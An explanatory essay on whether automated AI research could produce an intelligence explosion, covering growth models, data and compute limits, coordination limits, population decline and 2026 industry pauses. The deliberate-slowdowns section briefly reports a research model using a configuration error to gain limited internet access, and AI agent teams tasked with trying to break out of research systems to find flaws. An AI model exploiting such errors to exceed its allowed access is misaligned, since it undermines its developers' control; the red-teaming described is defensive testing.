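If computing power (T) stays fixed at 100, capability can never exceed T², or 10,000, however good the algorithms (A) become. Machine researchers could make A explode without affecting capability. Doubling computing power would raise the ceiling fourfold.

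They present this as an extreme case and say the real situation may be better. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected computing power to keep growing. If that growth stopped, they would have good reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this kind of shift directed technical change.

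The historical data fit both explanations, so we can't use them to determine whether such algorithms exist. If they do, some of the useful ones would be hard to find. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention with large benefits at scale may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test. A company with limited computing power could discard it without learning how useful it is at scale.

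The scale used to measure progress is also a problem for the estimate that software could improve 10-trillion-fold. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects, also measures progress in effective compute but warns that this combines different kinds of progress in one number. For example, developers can train a small model to copy a large one, so that an existing ability needs much less compute, but this does less to create abilities that no model has yet. Software could thus become far more efficient at what AI can already do while the best systems improved much more slowly.

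### Running out of data

AI systems also need data to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some of this progress can't be repeated. For instance, removing duplicated text from a collection of web pages improves training, but a developer can remove the duplicates only once.

Machines may be able to produce other kinds of data themselves. After the main training, developers give models practice problems that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a test. AI systems could write more of these problems, so full automation might relieve this shortage. More machine labour would help less in fields where nobody can check an answer quickly, such as drug development, where a new drug has to go through a trial.

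Others doubt that data will be a serious bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2024 study arguing that most new algorithms let models learn more from the same data. If so, better software would directly ease the data shortage.

A shortage of data might also limit some abilities and not others. AI could become far better than people at optimising algorithms while improving slowly at practical work that has little training data. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. It could continue inside AI research for some time without a comparable acceleration in the rest of the economy.

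### An explosion below the ceiling

A ceiling limits how large an intelligence explosion can become, but it rules out an explosion only if it is close. Software has recently improved about threefold a year. At that rate, a 10-trillion-fold improvement would take 27 years, and a billionfold improvement, the low end of the range, would take 19. Even if software could improve only a thousandfold, that would take more than six years at the recent rate, and achieving it in one year would still be dramatic.

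A distant ceiling does not guarantee a large explosion, because acceleration would end when r fell below 1, well before progress reached the ceiling and r reached zero. Suppose the ceiling is a 10-trillion-fold improvement in software, and r falls by the same amount with each tenfold improvement until it reaches zero there. If r starts at 1.2, acceleration ends after an improvement of about 150-fold, or four and a half years of progress at the recent rate. If r starts at 3, acceleration ends after an improvement of more than 400-million-fold.

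Shortages of computing power could stop an explosion much earlier, but companies can build more computers. Progress might then come in bursts, with rapid gains from software followed by waits for new chips and data centres. These waits would lengthen the generation time, and slower growth in spending on computers would lengthen it further.

People doing all the research would face the same final ceiling, but they would probably take longer to reach it.

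## Could progress settle at a steady linear rate?

Progress could settle at a linear rate, adding about the same absolute amount every year, but the standard growth model produces this outcome only under narrow conditions. Whether progress already looks linear depends on the unit of measurement, because the same technology can improve linearly on one scale and exponentially on another.

### Linear on which scale?

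Suppose a technology improves tenfold every decade, from 1 to 10 to 100 to 1,000. The base-10 logarithms of these numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so exponential growth appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale. Linear progress would add 9 each decade, going from 1 to 10 to 19 to 28, and would appear as a straight line on an ordinary scale.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), calculated by Epoch AI, combines an AI model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The best score has risen by a roughly constant number of points a year, so progress looks linear on this measure, even though the computing power behind the leading models has grown exponentially.

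Suppose that a tenfold increase in computing power always adds 20 points to such a score. If companies increase their computing power tenfold every two years, the score rises by 10 points a year. If a tenfold increase takes four years, the score rises by only 5. The score keeps rising at a steady rate only if computing power keeps multiplying at the same pace.

Like Elo ratings in chess, points on an index don't directly measure how much research a system can do, so a linear rise in the index could mean either linear or exponential growth in research effort. If every 10 points doubled the useful research a system could do, effort would grow exponentially, but if every 10 points added only a fixed amount, it would grow linearly.

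### What constant research effort produces

The ideas production function has a linear case of its own. If research effort, L, is constant, then L^λ is also constant. Call it c:

dA/dt = c·A^(1−β)

Moving the A terms to one side and integrating from a starting level of 1 gives

A = (1 + β·c·t)^(1/β)

Since A starts at 1, c is also the initial growth rate. After a long time, the 1 inside the brackets hardly matters, and A grows in proportion to t^(1/β), which is linear only if β is exactly 1.

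The table shows what a constant research effort would achieve if growth started at 10% a year.

| β | Long-run path | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years | Growth rate after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (computer chips) | t⁵ | 5.4 | 32 | 243 | 3.3% |
| 1 | t | 3.0 | 6.0 | 11 | 0.9% |
| 3.1 (US economy) | t^0.32 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.3% |

With the β for chips, the absolute gain per year keeps rising, and after a century it is 81 times its starting size. With the β for the US economy, the annual gain shrinks to about a tenth of its starting size. Percentage growth falls towards zero in all three cases.

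Linear progress is therefore one point in a continuous range of possible paths. If research effort on a technology stopped growing, its progress would probably speed up or slow down over time rather than stay linear.

### Has productivity grown in a straight line?

In *Additive Growth*, the economist Thomas Philippon (2022) argues that productivity has grown linearly. He studies total factor productivity, the measure that Bloom and colleagues used for the whole economy. On a scale where the US level in 1947 is 1, he finds that it has risen by about 0.0245 every year. That was growth of about 2.5% a year at first, but only about 1.2% 40 years later, when productivity had doubled. The much-discussed slowdown in US productivity growth therefore appears in the percentage rate but not in the size of the yearly gain.

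In one test, he fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to US productivity data for 1947 to 1983, then used both to predict productivity up to 2019. Both fitted the early data about equally well, but the straight line forecast the later data much better. He then made repeated ten-year forecasts for 23 countries from 1890 onwards. The linear model did better in every country, and the exponential model's typical errors were 30% to 60% larger. Productivity followed a nearly straight line even in Taiwan, where it rose about fivefold between 1955 and 2017.

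Even if productivity grows linearly, income can grow faster than linearly. As productivity rises, companies find it worthwhile to invest in more machines and buildings, which raises output further. In Philippon's model, living standards rise by a larger absolute amount each year, even though their percentage growth falls towards zero.

In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve (not Charles Jones), López-Salido and Philippon (2026) tested the claim more formally with US data up to 2022. They initially gave the exponential model a 90% weight, then adjusted the weights according to how well each model predicted productivity ten years ahead. The linear model gained the larger weight in the 1970s and had almost all of it by 2022. Its average squared error was less than half that of the exponential model. Professional economists' long-term forecasts also resembled the linear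 model's.

Results for other countries were similar but less uniform. Ireland, whose GDP is an unusually poor guide to its income, was an exception, and the evidence for China was ambiguous. Callum Jones and colleagues also could not reject models that curve upwards less strongly than an exponential. Their test is therefore good evidence against constant percentage growth but weaker evidence for an exactly straight line.

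### Why the line breaks

Philippon's straight line does not extend far into the past, so to fit earlier history he needs several lines, each steeper than the one before. He links most of these changes in slope to general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which affect much of the economy.

| Start of the new line | Annual gain, as a share of productivity at the start |
|---|---|
| About 1650 | 0.35% |
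| About 1830 | 0.82% |
| About 1930 | 3.26% |

The figures before 1890 come from British income per person, used as a rough substitute for productivity. They don't account for changes in working hours, which might explain some of the growth after 1650.

The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* describes the evidence for recent decades as compelling but the model as incomplete, because it doesn't explain the breaks between eras. Philippon suggests that a new era might have a 0.5% to 1% chance of starting in any given year. A constant chance would not explain why the second era lasted only about 100 years when the first lasted 180, or why the last jump was so large. Over the whole period, growth was much faster than linear.

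The more serious difficulty for anyone predicting a linear future is that research effort was growing all along. As Bloom and colleagues found, US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity roughly tripled. If the annual gain stayed constant and λ was 1, each gain needed 23 times the effort by the end, so

3^(β−1) = 23, which gives β ≈ 3.9

With a β that large, a constant research effort would produce growth in proportion to t^0.26, far slower than linear. Callum Jones and colleagues infer from the straight line that β is close to 1, but that follows only if research effort was constant. They concede that their model does not solve the puzzle of falling research productivity. If US productivity has grown linearly, it did so because research effort grew rapidly, and its growth would probably slow further if that effort levelled off.

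Philippon doubts exponential growth because few inventions help to improve the tools that produced them. A microscope can help researchers find new medicines, but he argues that the benefit is limited unless those medicines help to build better microscopes, which help to find better medicines, and so on. He finds it hard to think of such loops outside computer manufacturing, and in services he considers exponential growth "all but impossible short of a true AI revolution". AI that improves AI research would be such a loop, so the lack of them in most of the economy is little evidence about whether this one would work.

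### Rescher's law of logarithmic returns

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher made a similar claim about science in 1978. As Cotton-Barratt explains in a series of posts for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Rescher observed that the number of first-rate discoveries grew linearly while the resources devoted to science grew exponentially. He inferred that important findings, F, increase with the logarithm of total resources, R:

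F = k·log R

If R grows exponentially at a rate n, log R rises by n every year, so F rises by k·n. In *Epistemetrics*, Rescher names this law of logarithmic returns after the historian Edward Gibbon.

One explanation is that the costs of solving problems vary enormously. Suppose a field has 50 problems that cost $1 million to $10 million each, 50 that cost $10 million to $100 million, and 50 that cost $100 million to $1 billion. If researchers solve the cheapest problems first, each tenfold increase in total spending lets them solve roughly 50 more. Cotton-Barratt shows that the total benefit can follow the same pattern if the benefits of solving each problem vary less widely than the costs.

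Another explanation, which Philippon takes from Charles Jones, treats research as a random search in which only the best idea counts. If the quality of ideas follows an exponential distribution, each doubling of the number of ideas raises the expected quality of the best one by the same amount, so exponential growth in the number of ideas produces linear improvement.

Historical evidence partly supports the law. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested it on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, measuring progress by the number of first-rate contributors. The law held for mature fields. In their early phases, progress was closer to the square root of effort, so exponentially growing effort would still produce exponential progress, at half the growth rate. The returns also fluctuated strongly. But mathematicians' output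 of new formulas and theorems showed constant or increasing returns, so the result depends heavily on what counts as progress.

Even if Rescher's law is right, technology can improve faster than linearly, because findings can multiply each other's effects. Two breakthroughs that would each halve the cost of a product can together cut it to a quarter. A steady flow of such breakthroughs makes costs fall exponentially. Cotton-Barratt suggests that the same logarithmic law could explain both Moore's law, which looks like exponential progress, and the flat yearly number of new drugs, which looks like linear progress.

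The law doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion either. Suppose each tenfold increase in research effort produces five more important findings about AI software:

- If each finding doubles efficiency, five of them raise it 32-fold. The return to research, r, is log 32 / log 10, or 1.5, which is enough for the software loop to accelerate.
- If each finding raises efficiency by 20%, five of them raise it only 2.5-fold. In this case r is 0.4, and the loop slows down.

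Counting discoveries can't distinguish these cases. We would also have to know how much each discovery improves the machines that do the research.

### Chollet's argument against the singularity

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet applied similar reasoning to self-improving machines. He argues that science advances linearly even though the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. He thinks physics may have advanced slightly less between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before.

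Chollet illustrates diminishing returns in research with a simulation of a field that has a fixed number of possible discoveries, for example 100. Each discovery has a random importance and requires a random amount of effort. Researchers enter the field one after another, each with the same amount of effort to spend, and choose the remaining discoveries with the greatest total importance they can achieve. On average, the first researcher contributes 801 points of importance, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet describes this decline as exponential and concludes that growing resources and better tools only just make up for it, so progress is linear.

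These three figures don't show an exponential decline, since the second researcher contributes 61% less than the first but the third only 21% less than the second. Even if the decline were exponential, progress would be linear only if resources happened to grow at the matching rate.

Chollet's self-improving AI would need exponentially growing computing power to keep its progress linear. Without it, each discovery makes the AI faster but is less important than the one before, so its total knowledge approaches a limit. Its speed then levels off while its discoveries keep getting less important, and progress falls towards zero. If the exponential growth were fast enough, progress would be faster than linear.

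This conclusion assumes that there is only so much to discover about intelligence, which is the same as assuming a ceiling. Chollet accepts that progress could look exponential for a while if enough important discoveries remained. He also considers new paradigms, which open up new discoveries, but assumes that the supply of paradigms is finite too.

Chollet says that he has no data for the model and doesn't ask readers to treat it as more than a blog post. He later added a link to a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, which he thinks supplies the data. His impression that algorithms had become only a few times better since 1960 is hard to reconcile with Erdil and colleagues' estimate that the efficiency of computer vision software doubled every nine months from 2012 to 2022, a gain of about 10,000-fold. He could reply that our understanding of vision did not improve 10,000-fold,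 but efficiency is closer to what matters for the feedback loop.

### Steps that take a fixed time

Research by machines could also slow to a steady pace because some steps take a fixed time, however many researchers there are and however fast they analyze data. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists many such steps in the life sciences. Getting approval for experiments on people or animals takes months, as does agreeing to share data between universities, and revising a paper after peer review can take years.

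AI software research avoids most of these delays, which is one reason to expect different fields to speed up by different amounts. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* treats a field's speed-up as determined by three factors: the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive AI is at those tasks, and the strength of the field's bottlenecks.

Even with fixed delays, progress stays exponential rather than linear if each generation still improves the technology by a fixed percentage, as in Ord's account.

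### Limits on dividing the work

Machine researchers could become so numerous that they could no longer divide the work usefully. Trammell (2026) makes this argument for Epoch AI in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A factory owner who doubles every input can at least double output by repeating the same process, but two research teams that do the same work achieve almost nothing more than one would, because finding an algorithm twice is no more useful than finding it once. Extra researchers help only if they can work on different parts of a problem at the same time and combine their results.

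The parameter λ allows for some duplicated work but doesn't limit how fast progress can go. With λ at 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and a trillion times as many make it a million times as fast. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

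He therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", meaning anything that helps researchers divide, coordinate and combine their work. An accurate simulator of the factory would be one example, because engineers could test many changes in it at once. Another is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate the work of many AI agents on one project. Useful research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort that these tools make usable.

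No company could have enough chips to try every possible setting of a model's parameters at once. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Storing them all would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

Trammell describes two more realistic constraints. The first is that some calculations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Suppose a project needs ten experiments, each of which takes 30 days and depends on the result of the one before. The project takes 300 days whether the company has one cluster of computers or a thousand. More clusters would let the company run more projects side by side, but only faster chips or better methods would shorten this project.

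The second constraint is coordination. A million machine researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and spread themselves across promising ideas. Better tools can let more of them work together productively, but developing those tools is a research problem with the same constraints.

### Soft and hard limits

What happens after full automation depends on how fast the coordination tools improve. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

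- **No binding limit:** The tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, so the usual models still apply.
- **Soft limit:** The tools improve faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research effort. Progress still explodes, but later.
- **Hard limit:** The tools improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

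In a simple version of the software loop, let P be the most research effort that the tools can support. Once P is smaller than the available effort L, the growth rate of technology A is P^λ / A^β instead of L^λ / A^β. Progress then accelerates only if each 1% improvement in technology raises P by more than 1/r%, where r = λ/β.

The table uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.2, so r is 3. The number of machine researchers doubles whenever software efficiency doubles, and the first doubling takes a year.

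| Rise in P per doubling of efficiency | Each doubling, compared with the last | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no binding limit) | 24% shorter | 3.9 years | 4.1 years |
| 41% (soft limit) | 7% shorter | 7.5 years | 11 years |
| 26% (hard limit) | the same | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0% | 15% longer | 20 years | 101 years |

Even the hard limit produces exponential, not linear, growth. In the last row, where the tools never improve, P is constant and the extra machine researchers are useless. Progress then grows as t^(1/β), here t⁵, just as it would with a constant research effort. In this model, machine research would settle at a linear rate only if the tools stopped improving and β were 1, or if β were larger and the tools improved at exactly the rate needed to offset the growing difficulty.

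The tools probably wouldn't stay the same, since machines could help improve them. Trammell expects that the change from human to machine researchers could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. New copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and experimental records. But there would still be a limit after that jump, and a fast-growing population of machine researchers could reach it.

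Research could also speed up in ways that do not depend on the number of AI researchers. Each one could become better at choosing experiments. AI systems would presumably not leave a company to start a competitor, which might also help. Developers might eventually build groups of AI researchers that think in more varied ways than a human team of the same size. Copies of today's systems lack that variety, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

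Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he objects to the usual evidence for it, such as Forethought's estimates of r. If software had improved more slowly than research effort grew, his model would also predict no explosion with fixed inputs. But if software improved faster, that would not be enough to show that an explosion would follow, because human research teams were rarely large enough to reach the limits of coordination.

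Researchers have barely studied how quickly those limits can rise. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The results would show at what group size extra agents start mostly repeating each other's work. Rerunning the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools can raise that size.

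## Could progress stall or go backwards?

Progress could stall if the number of researchers kept shrinking, if AI companies ran short of computing power, or if governments or the companies halted the work. Technology would go backwards only if people also lost knowledge faster than they added to it.

The word "stagnation" can refer to three different outcomes:

- **Slower growth:** The yearly percentage gain shrinks, but the technology can still pass any given level if people wait long enough.
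- **A standstill:** The technology approaches a finite level and never passes it, even though better versions are possible.
- **Decline:** People forget how to do things they used to be able to do.

With a constant number of researchers, technology improves more and more slowly but never stops improving. If λ is 1, β is 3.1 and growth starts at 1% a year, technology takes about 240 years to double and about 940 years to triple. A standstill requires the number of researchers to keep falling. Technology can't decline under the ideas production function, because the function's right-hand side is never negative.

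### A workforce that keeps shrinking

Most models of economic growth assume a constant or growing population. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) asks what happens if the population shrinks instead. When he wrote, women in rich countries were having an average of about 1.7 children, and a stable population needs slightly more than two.

Suppose the number of researchers falls at a constant rate η (eta), so that L = L₀·e^(−ηt). Putting this into the ideas production function and moving the A terms to one side gives

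A^(β−1) dA = L₀^λ · e^(−ληt) dt

Integrating both sides from today's level, A₀, gives

(A^β − A₀^β) / β = L₀^λ · (1 − e^(−ληt)) / (λη)

Today's growth rate, g₀, is L₀^λ / A₀^β. Dividing by A₀^β and rearranging therefore gives

A/A₀ = [1 + (β·g₀/(λη)) · (1 − e^(−ληt))]^(1/β)

As time passes, e^(−ληt) shrinks to zero and technology approaches

A*/A₀ = (1 + β·g₀/(λη))^(1/β)

If growth is now 1% a year and the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, technology stops rising at 4.1^(1/3.1), or 1.58, times its current level.

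If λ is 1, a workforce that shrinks by 1% a year will only ever do as much work in total as today's workforce would do in 100 years. Progress therefore levels off at the point that a constant workforce would reach in a century.

The table shows the level of technology, starting from 1, for three workforces.

| Number of researchers | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years | 300 years | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
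| Falls 1% a year | 1.29 | 1.42 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.58 |
| Stays constant | 1.35 | 1.58 | 1.89 | 2.12 | no limit |
| Grows 1% a year | 1.43 | 1.81 | 2.66 | 3.75 | no limit |

After 50 years, the shrinking workforce is only about 4% behind the constant one. People living early in such a decline would struggle to tell a coming standstill from ordinary slow growth.

Jones puts the eventual gain in income at 60% to 90%, depending on the values of λ and β. Even if research did not get harder (β = 0), income would stop rising at about 2.7 times today's level. He calls this outcome the Empty Planet, in which living standards stagnate "for a population that gradually vanishes".

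The final level can be much higher in a field that improves quickly. If transistor counts were still growing by 35% a year and β was 0.2, a chip research workforce that shrank by 1% a year could eventually raise them by a factor of about 33,000 (8⁵). Current kinds of chips would probably reach their physical limits long before that. A shrinking population would therefore have little effect on AI over the next few decades, though it is a serious threat to long-run economic growth.

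### How fast will the population shrink?

The United Nations (2024) expects the world's population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN still listed this edition of its projections as the latest in September 2026. AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* reports that the head of the UN's Population Division put the chance of a peak this century at about 80%.

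One person in four already lives in a country whose population has peaked. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that the populations of 126 other countries, including India, Nigeria and the United States, will keep growing until at least 2054.

Jones's result depends on what happens after the population peaks, and most projections stop at 2100. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, describes how the demographer Samir KC extended a widely used set of scenarios to 2300. In the central scenario, women eventually have 1.75 children each on average, and the population falls by 58% between 2100 and 2300, to about 4.2 billion. The other scenarios range from about 1 billion people to more than 15 billion.

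A 58% fall over 200 years is an average decline of about 0.43% a year. If the number of researchers fell at that rate forever, technology that was initially growing at 1% a year would nearly double before it stopped growing.

Nobody can forecast birth rates in 2250 with any confidence. According to Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?*, an earlier study projected 2 to 26 billion people in 2300, with a median of 7.5 billion. Jones also mentions that the decline might reverse if birth rates recover as the status of women improves, or if groups that have many children come to make up a larger share of the population. He gives the example of Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, where women have had more than seven children each in recent decades.

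### Avoiding a standstill

A society with a falling population can keep its number of researchers constant by employing a larger share of its people in research. Only about one person in 700 is a full-time researcher today. If the population fell by 0.43% a year, this share would have to rise at the same rate, and would take more than 800 years to reach 5%. Even if the population fell by 1% a year, it would take about 350 years.

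That is enough to postpone a standstill for centuries, but it would only preserve the slow growth that a constant workforce can produce. It would also have drawbacks. An ageing society needs many people to look after the old, and if Ekerdt and Wu are right, the average ability of researchers falls as the profession takes in a larger share of the workforce.

Better education could also make up for some of the decline. IIASA's *Human capital growth persists with upcoming population decline* weights people by their human capital relative to the 2015 world average, so a well-educated person counts as more than one person. By that measure, a population can shrink while its productive capacity grows. But better education is also only a temporary source of growth.

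Governments could try to raise birth rates. In Jones's model, parents pay most of the cost of raising a child, while everyone benefits from the ideas the child may later have, so families choose to have too few children. A policy that corrected this early enough could return the economy to a growing population with rising living standards, which Jones calls the Expanding Cosmos.

He also finds that a society can wait too long to reverse a population decline. After a long decline, few people are left and the remaining problems are very hard, so an extra child adds little to progress. Even an ideal planner who cared about future generations might then let the population keep shrinking. This finding is weaker than the basic result because it depends on the details of his model and on how the planner values additional people.

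In his 2022 discussion slides on *The End of Economic Growth?*, the economist Sam Kortum asks how much of this should worry us. He feels wistful imagining the last million people on Earth, but writes, "not sure I care if they're only 2.7 times richer than us". The disappearance of almost everyone would matter far more than the survivors' incomes.

Machines are the other possible source of research effort. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, a post on the blog For Our Posterity, quotes Jones on the prospect that AI could "augment or even replace people as researchers". Avoiding a standstill takes much less automation than causing an explosion. Suppose the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, machine work is abundant and the number of human researchers falls by 1% a year. Research effort then stays constant if machines take over 0.5% of the remaining human tasks each year. If they take over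 1%, effort grows by 1% a year, as it would with a growing population.

### A stall in AI before machines do the research

AI progress could slow much sooner than world population growth, because it has depended on rapid growth in computing power. If that growth ended before machines could do most of the research, the feedback loop might never become strong enough to drive progress by itself.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much difference this would make. It uses METR's time horizon, which measures task length by how long the task takes a person. In the paper's model, a system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency grows according to the ideas production function, but with computing power for experiments in place of researchers.

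If computing power for experiments grows at a constant rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. The growth rates of training compute, algorithmic efficiency and the time horizon are therefore all proportional to the growth rate of total computing power. If a company's computing power starts to grow half as fast, its time horizon will also grow half as fast.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms, so differences between them mainly reflect computing power. Time horizon rose in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales as training compute increased over about four orders of magnitude. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, partly because developers did not increase training data along with model size. Whitfill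 and colleagues do not consider this evidence decisive.

They then used OpenAI's spending forecasts, which imply that its computing power will grow at about the historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. In that scenario, an AI system that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months for two more years, then every 14 months. A milestone four doublings away would arrive about four months late, and a milestone ten doublings away would arrive almost four years late.

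The calendar dates are based on data up to 2025 and a single company's plans, so the size of the delays is more informative than the years. The model also leaves out researchers, human or machine. Whitfill and colleagues state that this rules out a software-only explosion by assumption, so their forecast isn't evidence against one. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the model. Halving the growth of computing power alone then reduces the growth of the time horizon by three eighths instead of half, if researchers and computing power matter equally for algorithms, r is 1, and both inputs have been growing at the same rate.

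### Running out of money or electricity

Spending on AI can't grow faster than the economy forever. Suppose AI companies spend 0.5% of the world's output on computers, this spending doubles every year, and output grows by 3% a year. After eight years, they would be spending everything the world produces. If spending grew by 50% a year instead, this would take 14 years. Investors would stop much earlier.

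Computing power would keep growing after that, because spending could still rise with the economy and chips would probably keep getting cheaper. If computing power per dollar improved by 40% a year, the total would grow by about 44% a year instead of 180%. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would then double about every 20 months.

The calculation leaves out the economic loop, in which revenue from better AI pays for more computing power. The limit therefore matters most if it comes before AI becomes very useful. By the time companies were spending several per cent of world output, AI might already have automated much of its own research.

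Cunningham and colleagues list electricity, capital and economic growth as possible constraints on computing power. Local opposition to data centres could have the same effect as an electricity shortage, since even a company with plenty of money would have to wait for its computers. At least one leading company had no trouble raising capital in late 2026. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November by selling shares to the public, the largest such sale in history.

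### Deliberate slowdowns

AI companies paused or delayed parts of their own work several times in 2026, mainly because of concerns about safety and security.

| When | Company | What it stopped or delayed | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| By August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days |
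| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. It usually follows pre-training, the expensive first stage in which the model learns from a very large dataset.

In its August statement, OpenAI said it wanted time to strengthen its monitoring and test its research systems for weaknesses. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. The September pause followed an incident in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws in software the company used. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1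 October. The company did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model until at least January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted more time to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. The delay was not a response to an incident. UA.News adds that smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time, and that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay.

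A pause of this kind delays progress, but growth then resumes at the same percentage rate. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every six months, a complete six-week halt leaves a company about 15% below the level it would otherwise have reached. The pauses of 2026 were much less than a complete halt, so their effect was probably smaller.

Anthropic also announced a rule that targets the feedback loop. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. This adds two weeks to each generation. If a generation takes six months, the wait slows progress by only about 7%, but if generations shrank to two weeks, it would halve the pace. The rule is experimental, covers one company, and lets Anthropic use older models during the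 wait.

Longer slowdowns would require competitors to slow down together. OpenAI said its September pause hurt its competitive position. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown. It describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another in September.

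Amodei now wants federal law to make companies assess a model's risks before training, before internal use and before release. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before it passes each threshold. If governments enforced such limits, they would cap progress even if machines could do all of the research.

So far, these are proposals, and the pauses lasted weeks. The pauses show that companies are able and sometimes willing to interrupt their most advanced training. They are weak evidence that anyone could stop AI progress for years, especially since both OpenAI pauses ended while OpenAI's competitors were still developing models.

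### How a society can lose technology

None of these slowdowns would make technology decline. To include decline in the ideas production function, we can subtract a term for lost knowledge:

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β) − δ·A

Here δ (delta) is the share of technology that people lose each year. If the number of researchers stays constant, technology rises until new discoveries only replace what people forget. If the number of researchers falls, n is negative in Jones's growth formula, g = λn/β. With a fall of 1% a year, a λ of 1 and a β of 3.1, technology eventually shrinks by about 0.32% a year, provided that δ is at least 0.32%.

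The best-known possible example of technological decline is the isolated island of Tasmania. Jones notes that, according to Kremer, Tasmanian technology declined over thousands of years. Kremer thought this might show that knowledge can be lost, but he thought such losses were probably "of limited importance when looking at the world as a whole".

Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians stopped making bone tools and eating scaled fish several thousand years ago. In 2004, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that this happened because a small, isolated population can lose difficult skills even if everyone tries to learn from its most skilled members.

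In his model, each learner copies the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most learners do worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or insight. A larger population has more learners, so it is more likely that at least one of them equals or surpasses the teacher. The change in average skill per generation is

change in skill = −a + b·(0.577 + ln N)

N is the number of learners, a measures how much skill a typical learner loses in copying, and b measures how widely the results vary. Skill stays the same when the population is

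N* = e^(a/b − 0.577)

If a/b is 8, this critical population is about 1,700 people, and for a harder skill with a/b at 9, it is about 4,500. An isolated population of 4,000, roughly the size often given for Tasmania when Europeans arrived, would keep improving at the easier skill but gradually lose the harder one. Contact with other groups can prevent that loss by adding more people to learn from.

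Critics dispute both the history and the model. The Tasmanians may have sensibly given up fishing because seals and shellfish were better sources of food. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that differences in hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on environment than on population size. In 2016, Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected that people in traditional societies learn many skills from their parents, so a model in which everyone copies the best person overstates the importance of population size.

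Some evidence also supports Henrich. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten societies in Oceania and found that those with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones. But the sample is small, and the result does not show what happened in Tasmania.

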